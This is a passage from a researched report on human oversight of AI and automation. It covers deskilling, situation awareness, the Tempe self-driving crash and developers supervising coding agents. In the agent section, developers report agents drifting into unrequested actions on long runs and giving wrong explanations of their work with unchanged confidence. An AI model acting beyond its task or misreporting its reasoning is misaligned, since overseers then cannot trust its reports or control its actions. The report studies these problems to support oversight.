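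The experiment supports the curve better than it supports this explanation. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and their measure counted every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the well-informed end of the curve rests on few people. Hardly anybody had domain knowledge, as participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

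A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separately counted how often people wrongly switched their answers to follow the AI. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. Across all trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and survey participants in 9.0%. Across only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for survey participants.

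Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years later and were much better at the task itself, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft probably doesn't fully explain it. By the study's measure, the cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%.

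Doctors have far more domain knowledge than these participants, but wrong advice still misleads them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Such physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some of the doctors that it came from an AI.

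Radiologists diagnosed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The radiologists were much better at rating the inaccurate advice as poor, and they also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so doctors who say they distrust AI may be no better protected from its mistakes.

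| Result on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosed both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Diagnosed both correctly | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Expertise helped, but many experts still got both cases wrong. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who did so "susceptible", but two cases are probably too few to justify that label. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, which is close to what happened. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show which doctors were misled by the advice and which would have got the case wrong anyway.

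Experts may have more to lose than others from an AI's help on hard cases. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older study, in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer that marked possible cancers. With the computer, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. With only six readers, the size of that loss is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. But the pattern makes sense if the computer missed many of the difficult cancers and the lack of a mark reassured readers who would otherwise have looked harder.

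Skilled people working with language models sometimes reject correct suggestions and sometimes accept wrong ones. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents and then settled on a final answer. They passed up correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. Teams did worst when one agent repeated their own wrong answer. They then failed to take the other agent's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time, and the strongest teams were particularly prone to this. The agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered between 30% and 80% of questions correctly. With more accurate agents, passing up good suggestions would do a team more harm.

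Experts seem to be at particular risk of over-relying on AI just outside their own field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which they did, and gives the example of an experienced software developer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. She knows what good code looks like in general and can follow most of what she reads, so she feels able to judge it, but she doesn't know the pitfalls of that language. A beginner wouldn't know them either, but might be more likely to ask somebody. The internal medicine physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were arguably in a similar position to the developer, since they read chest X-rays regularly without being specialists.

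### Bainbridge's ironies

In all these experiments, people brought a fixed amount of knowledge to the task, but using the system for months or years may change how much they know. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about mostly automated industrial plants.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with what the designer couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people keep by using it, but the machine now does the routine work, so the operators get little practice. They also have to step in when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than they needed before, even though they now have less. Watching is a poor substitute for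 practice because it is tiring and gives people little to do. The resulting loss of performance is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge also concluded that the first automated plants worked well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, which later operators would not have done. She added that an organisation may have to spend more on training as its machines become more reliable, because its staff almost never get to practise on real failures.

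Much of this carries over to the doctor. If the system is right 99 times in 100, she has little reason to work out a dose herself, and the hundredth case may well be an unusual patient. One important difference is that she has to notice the failure herself, whereas Bainbridge's operators often knew that the machine had failed when they had to take over. A loss of skill could therefore leave her approving wrong doses without any emergency to reveal the problem.

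### Does it happen? The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

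*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

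| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, doctors did no better than they had before the centres bought it, although the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

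This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed in those months could have caused the fall. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, but those differences should have raised the rate. The association remained after adjustment for age, sex and reason for referral. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those early rates had been unusually high by chance.

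Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

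Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who has stopped looking hard can start again without the retraining that a lost skill would require. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, at about 0.06, so the missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous.

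A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
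|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the Norwegian measure may have missed it, because it left out polyps under 5 millimetres. The trial was also not randomised, since every doctor went through the periods in the same order.

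They also report that Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Evidence across medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The 6-point fall is therefore not an established effect of using AI, and one Norwegian trial does not prove that doctors are safe from deskilling.

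### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The doctors in Poland had learned to find adenomas long before they worked with AI, but a trainee who has AI from her first day may never learn to find them alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, because AI can improve people's performance today while reducing what they learn.

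The Norwegian results show how easily better performance with AI can be mistaken for learning. While inexperienced doctors had AI, their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and a supervisor could have concluded that they were learning fast. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no lasting improvement once the AI was gone. The AI didn't visibly harm these doctors' skills, but their better results had mostly depended on having it. Several of them did very few examinations after it was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

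AI may help beginners learn in some settings. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in their talent or teachers could easily have affected the result.

People who choose to learn with AI probably differ from people who don't, and randomised studies can deal with this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which is about AI and the training of elite professionals, cites one such study, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), on how AI help affects the learning of coding skills. To measure learning, a study like this has to give everyone the final test without AI, because a score earned with AI shows what the person and the AI can do together.

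An organisation can lose its expertise without any individual getting worse. Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors who can all work out a dose unaided, and two retire each year. If their replacements trained with the dosing system and can't work without it, half the doctors will be unable to check its doses after five years. A test that compares each doctor with her own past results would show no decline, because the ten older doctors still have the skill and the ten newer ones never had it. To detect the loss, the hospital would have to compare its newer staff with a fixed standard, or with what earlier trainees could do at the same stage.

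### Testing what people know

The most direct test is to take the AI away and see how a person does. Ordinary work is a poor way to test an individual because it takes so many cases. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations in each period to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's adenoma detection rate with the usual statistical reliability. The Polish study had about 76 per doctor in total, which is why Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading much into individual results. A set of past cases with known answers is much more efficient, since the hospital can choose difficult ones and give every doctor the same set.

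To find out whether a doctor can spot an AI's mistakes, a hospital has to plant errors in the AI's advice, as Gaube and colleagues did for two of their eight X-rays. Testing her on unaided cases isn't enough, because she may reason well alone and still give way to a confident suggestion. Two errors are too few to judge an individual doctor. If she had an even chance of catching each error, she would miss both a quarter of the time, but she would miss ten out of ten only about once in a thousand. The errors should also resemble the system's real failures. A plausible dose based on a patient's old weight is a better test of whether she knows the system than a dose a hundred times too high, which only tests whether she is paying attention.

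When she misses a planted error, the hospital can help find out why by showing her the case again without time pressure and telling her that the recommendation may be wrong. If she now finds the error, she has the knowledge and was probably rushed or too trusting. If she still can't find it, she needs training or somebody else should check those cases.

To test system knowledge, the hospital can ask her to predict, before she sees any output, which of twenty patients the system will get wrong. General questions about AI are less useful. Kahn and colleagues' cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but a person can know how machine learning works without knowing which weight the dosing system uses. The muting decisions in the quiz tournament are a good model, because players had to act on what they believed about a particular agent and the score showed whether they were right. All these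 methods have worked as research tools, but that doesn't establish that a hospital that uses them routinely will make fewer mistakes.

### Keeping the knowledge

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people should regularly practise without AI. The hospital might have doctors work out the dose themselves one day a week before seeing the system's figure. But such practice may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If the cause was a loss of focus, extra unaided work won't help unless somebody also tells the doctors how they did. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order, and for research into why doctors' behaviour changes.

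Training on failure cases is meant to build system knowledge. Gaube and colleagues propose that new users work through a library of selected cases showing the system's strengths and weaknesses, but they don't specify how this should be done in practice. The quiz teams provide some indirect support for such training. Their inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds as they saw more of their agents' successes and mistakes, but they were also getting used to the game, and no comparison group played without that feedback. Such training also goes out of date, because system updates can remove old failures and introduce new ones.

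A hospital could also give AI help to the people who gain most from it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend it mainly for trainees and early-career doctors, since experienced doctors showed no measurable benefit, and the mammogram results support this. However, trainees still have to learn the skill. A reasonable compromise might be to give them AI for patients' sake but have them commit to their own finding first, though neither study tested that. But when the task is checking the AI, the hardest cases should go to people who have shown they can do them unaided. This takes senior staff time, and it fails if nobody can recognise the hard cases in advance.

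Second opinions help only if they are independent. In the quiz tournament, a second AI that agreed with the team's wrong answer made the team harder to correct. Human colleagues can mislead in the same way. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. The second doctor should therefore examine the patient's chart and write down a dose before she sees the system's figure or her colleague's. This may still not be enough if she trained on the same system and has the same gaps.

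## How do people lose track of what is happening?

A doctor who knows her pharmacology, knows the dosing system's weak points and has enough time can still approve a wrong dose if she doesn't know that the patient started bleeding an hour ago. Knowing the patient's current state is part of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided in 1988 into three levels: perception, understanding and projection.

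In a human-AI team, a person has to be aware of both the world and the AI system. According to the National Academies, people who oversee an AI system need to know its status, what information it has, and how well it is performing and is likely to perform. Take the nurse who watches a pump adjust a patient's insulin. It is two in the morning, and full awareness would look like this (blood sugar is in millimoles per litre):

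| Level | The patient | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Blood sugar is 7.0, down from 10.0 half an hour ago | It is in automatic mode and recently gave a large dose |
| Understanding | 7.0 is a safe level | The dose is bringing down a high reading, as intended |
| Projection | At this rate, blood sugar will reach 4.0 in 30 minutes and then become dangerously low | It will stop giving insulin, but it can't take back the dose already in the patient |

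Suppose the nurse gets the first two rows right, so she has read every number correctly and knows what each one means. But she hasn't worked out that the fall will continue, and she leaves to see other patients for an hour, assuming the pump will prevent a low reading. She keeps the power to stop the pump throughout, but by the time she comes back, stopping it will no longer help.

Situation awareness seems to matter for performance. The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where it predicted performance, in military operations and other fields. We can't tell from that count how often researchers looked for the link and didn't find it, though it would be surprising if knowing what is going on made no difference.

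### How awareness slips

The most basic reason people lose track is that they go from doing a task to watching it. People tend to remember what they work out themselves better than what they are told. A nurse who sets the insulin rate herself has to think about when the patient last ate and where the patient's blood sugar is heading. If the pump sets the rate, she can read the same numbers without thinking about either.

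People also find it hard to keep watching a system that works well for hours, because nearly every look at the screen confirms that nothing is wrong and their attention drifts to something more rewarding. Automation can also remove feedback that people used to get in the course of their work. A nurse who pricks a patient's finger every hour will notice that he is sweating and confused, both signs of low blood sugar, whereas a nurse at a central screen sees only what the designers chose to put there.

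In mode confusion, a person knows what instruction they gave the system but is wrong about which mode it is in, and so about what the instruction means. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as they intended. Some systems also change mode by themselves. An article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2024) describes an autopilot that switches from climbing to level flight as it nears the assigned altitude. Airlines put great effort into teaching pilots these sequences, but pilots still sometimes lose track of them.

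Finally, some systems act faster than anyone can follow. The National Academies accept that for such systems, in cyber operations for instance, nobody should expect a person on the loop to step in before an error occurs. The person may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on, but has no say in the individual action.

### What happens when people have to take over

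Endsley and her colleague Kiris tested the link between awareness and recovery in a 1995 experiment. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that applies rules taken from human specialists, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason for this loss was the shift from active to passive processing.

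In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber later tested which part of a task to automate. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked, it helped them most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

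Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the general pattern: more automation improves results when the system works but makes them worse when it fails. They compare this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. "DOA" is degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over more of a task or moves from gathering information towards deciding and acting.

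Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if results always improve as automation increases, −1 if they always get worse, and 0 if there is no relation.

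| As automation increases | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently results moved in one direction, so a hospital can't use them to predict how many more errors to expect. The first is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three are close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Results also differ between experiments. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scores −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure. In Endsley and Kaber's, awareness (+0.60) and reported workload (+0.80) both rose with more automation, whereas the general pattern is for both to fall.

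The researchers also looked separately at the six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action. The trade-off was much steeper in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after failure. This would be very useful to designers deciding how much to automate, but the −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no score for taking the task back by hand after a failure.

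### The dispute over the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skilled people doing complex jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Automation made no difference to air traffic controllers on any measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation when it worked and worse when it failed, which fits the trade-off. However, the meta-analysis has no score for how well they took over by hand. More automation worsened military personnel's routine performance in one of two experiments and made no difference in the other. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of power stations or cockpits shouldn't rely on it.

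Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures either without automation or with a computerised system that provided one of three degrees of it. More automation didn't make the crews worse at dealing with a fault, and their situation awareness went up.

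One strong reply from Wickens and colleagues is that a plant valve failed in the simulator while the automated procedures kept working. Automation that helps people manage faults should make them better at it as long as the automation itself works. The experiment is therefore somewhat reassuring about plants with reliable automation, but it didn't test what happens when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

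In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues grant that the evidence for complex work is ambiguous. The meta-analysis has a further weakness that affects both sides of the argument. It counted some errors, such as failing to notice a wrong recommendation, as signs of lost awareness, so its finding on awareness is partly a finding about errors.

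It seems reasonable to believe the trade-off holds for people who have handed over the choice of action and suddenly have to take it back. Its size among experienced professionals is unknown. The meta-analysis also doesn't support the popular advice to aim for a medium level of automation, because it found no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It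 allows an unusually exact comparison of what the car's software registered with what the operator was looking at.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
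| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down, then up at the road at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

In Endsley's terms, the software perceived the woman early enough but failed at comprehension and projection. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which was the best evidence that she was walking into the car's path.

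The operator did not reach the first level. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, although she told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The street was lit well enough for her to see the woman, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

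The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. She had completed the same 11-mile route in self-driving mode 73 times. Uber had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car was in self-driving mode. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

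Even an attentive operator would have known little about what the car's software was doing. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second without alerting her. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to spot a real danger and act. She could have seen the woman but had no way to know that the car had misjudged where the woman was going. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that it was about to hand back control, and she had taken the wheel three seconds later. The alert before the crash came a fifth of a second before impact.

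One crash can't show how often automation leads drivers to look away from the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, but others did not.

### Watching AI agents

Developers can also lose track of what a software agent is doing, because they can walk away while it works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into themes.

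The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning during a run. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking too long. One said that after half an hour to an hour, an agent would start doing things it had never been asked to do. When developers caught a mistake midway, correcting the agent often failed, and they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

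Their effort went into the time before and after the run. Beforehand they set limits on what the agent could touch, agreed a plan with it and cut the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the result, mostly with the help of four shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan.** If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it.
- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct, sometimes without reading it.
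- **Skimming.** They ran an eye over summaries, file names and the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything odd.
- **Deferring on unfamiliar ground.** When they didn't know a programming library or language, they generally took the agent's word for it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair for some of them. A good test can be better evidence than reading the code while tired, and a developer who has settled the plan has already made many of the important decisions. But each shortcut replaces awareness of what the agent did with a substitute that can fail. An agent may depart from its plan. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and several developers had the agent write or run them. One developer felt safer when two agents agreed, but their agreement is weak evidence if both make the same kind of mistake.

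The loss showed up later, when developers had to change the code. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size, because their understanding of code they hadn't written was "very surface level". Others refused to accept such a shallow understanding. One developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, since colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

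We can't tell from the study how common any of this is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All of them used agents at least weekly, and most worked at technology firms with generous budgets. They described their own habits, and nobody checked the descriptions against logs. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which makes skipping the monitoring more defensible than it would be with an agent that works unattended for hours. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that less experienced users have a harder time, and they may well be right, but they didn't interview any such users.

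### Finding out whether somebody has lost track

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the person can't predict, blanks the screens, asks questions about the situation and compares the answers with the truth. The researcher might ask the nurse what the blood sugar is, whether the pump is raising or lowering the insulin, and what the blood sugar will be in half an hour. If she scores 9 out of 10 on perception, 8 out of 10 on understanding and 3 out of 10 on projection, her main difficulty is predicting what will happen next, and a bigger display of the current reading won't fix that.

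SAGAT's strength is that it tests people on current values, which Wickens and colleagues found missing in the nuclear study. Its main drawback is that nobody can freeze a real ward or a moving car, so it measures awareness in training and not during real events. It also depends on memory, so a nurse who looks up a number whenever she needs it may score badly once the screen goes blank. After a few freezes, people also learn which facts the researcher will ask about and start watching those.

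Researchers can avoid the freeze by asking questions in real time. The work continues with the screens on, and a colleague asks or the software displays a question such as "Which patient's blood sugar is falling fastest?" The researcher records both whether the answer is right and how long it takes, since somebody who is following events will answer quickly or know where to look. However, the question adds a task when the person may already be busy. A slow answer can mean that she has lost track or that she sensibly dealt with a patient first. The question can also prompt her to look up what she had missed, closing the gap it was meant to detect.

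A third approach is to ask the person what the AI will do next. This tests projection about the system directly, and it suits AI agents because they work in steps. If the pump keeps its rate unchanged at 95 of 100 checks, a nurse who always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time even if she knows nothing about the pump, so she should be judged on the other five. Correct predictions also don't show that she would notice a bad action, since a person can foresee what a system will do without asking whether it should. Gaze tracking and other ways of monitoring a driver are useful for showing where the driver is looking, but looking is only part of perception.

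### Keeping people aware

One remedy is to show people more of what the system is doing. The transparency model that Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army follows Endsley's levels. A display first shows the system's goals, plans and current actions, then the reasoning behind them, and then the outcome it projects and how uncertain that projection is. The insulin pump might show "lowering blood sugar to 7", then "large dose given because of high reading at 1:00", then "likely to fall below 4 by 2:30", a warning that would have kept the nurse at the bedside.

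Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People made better choices as the display added reasoning and then projections, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. In earlier research, Mercado and colleagues noted, more transparency had improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. A NASA lecture on automation also lists transparency as a way to reduce the effects of failure. The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that better displays helped, but it included too few experiments to be conclusive.

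Suppose the nurse watches eight pumps and needs 15 seconds to read each display, so a full round takes two minutes. If adding reasoning and projections doubles the reading time, the extra workload stretches a round to four minutes, and she sees each pump half as often. She will understand each patient better when she looks, but she will be slower to notice when one changes. Designers can limit this delay by showing the projection all the time and the reasoning only when she asks for it.

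With AI agents there is a further problem, because the reasoning on display may not match what the agent does. One of the developers put the share of wrong explanations at about 10%, and said the agent sounded just as confident in those cases. A record of actions, such as which files the agent changed, is safer evidence than its account of why. (Whether explanations help people judge a single recommendation is a question about reliance more than awareness.)

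Another remedy is to leave the choice of action with the person. Based on the meta-analysis, the pump might show the trend and the forecast but let the nurse set the rate. She would then have to think about where the blood sugar was going, which she didn't do at two in the morning. This would take more of the nurses' time, and blood sugar would probably be less steady on ordinary nights, since a pump can adjust every few minutes and a nurse can't. The trade-off makes sense where a person is likely to have to take over suddenly and doing it badly would be serious, but less so for a reliable system that can fail safely by stopping.

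When a system does hand control back, it can give the person a short summary of the current state, what has changed, what it was about to do and why it is stopping. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already relied on something similar, an agent's closing list of changes. But because the system writes the summary, any problem it failed to detect will be missing. The car in Tempe couldn't have warned its operator about a pedestrian, because it never classified the woman as one.

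The software could have alerted her that its classification was uncertain, though. By 4.2 seconds before impact, it had reclassified the object twice. If an alert had sounded then and the operator had again needed three seconds to take over, she would have had 1.2 seconds left to brake. At the braking rate Tempe police estimated for the car on that road, she could have slowed it from about 44 miles per hour to about 20. But a car that sounded an alert whenever it reclassified an object twice might do so all day, and its operator would soon learn to ignore the alerts. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software.

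## When do people rely on an AI too much or too little?

People can have enough time, knowledge and awareness of events and still give a system's output too much or too little weight. This can happen when they judge a single output by the system's general record. An operator who ignores an alert because the last twenty were false relies on the system too little if this alert is real, and a doctor who accepts a recommended dose because the last twenty were correct relies on it too much if this dose is wrong.

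### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. A doctor may distrust an AI dosing system but follow it anyway because the ward is full. She may also trust the system in general but overrule it in one case because she has just examined the patient.

Trust predicts reliance only roughly, so a hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in an AI will learn rather little about what they do with its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a route planner proposed new routes for a drone.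 When people could see the reason for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and trust no longer correlated with compliance.

The standard account of well-placed trust comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and they assess trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Suppose the hospital has checked the dosing system and the doctor on 1,000 past patients:

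| Patients | Number | System right | Doctor right on her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable kidney function | 900 | 873 (97%) | 810 (90%) |
| Changing kidney function | 100 | 77 (77%) | 85 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. If the system is right about 95% of the time and the doctor expects that, her trust is well calibrated across all her patients. If she thinks it never fails, she over-trusts it.

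Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. The system is 20 percentage points less accurate for patients whose kidney function is changing than for other patients. If the doctor trusts it equally for both groups, her trust has poor resolution, even though it matches the system's average accuracy.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A doctor might trust the system's arithmetic but not the body weights it retrieves, or be warier than usual the morning after a software update.

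If the doctor always follows the system, 950 patients get the right dose, compared with 958 if she follows it only for stable patients and uses her own judgement for the others. Good average calibration would not be enough to achieve this improvement, because she also has to know where the system is weak.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave over-reliance and under-reliance their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people will be able to do the remaining work.

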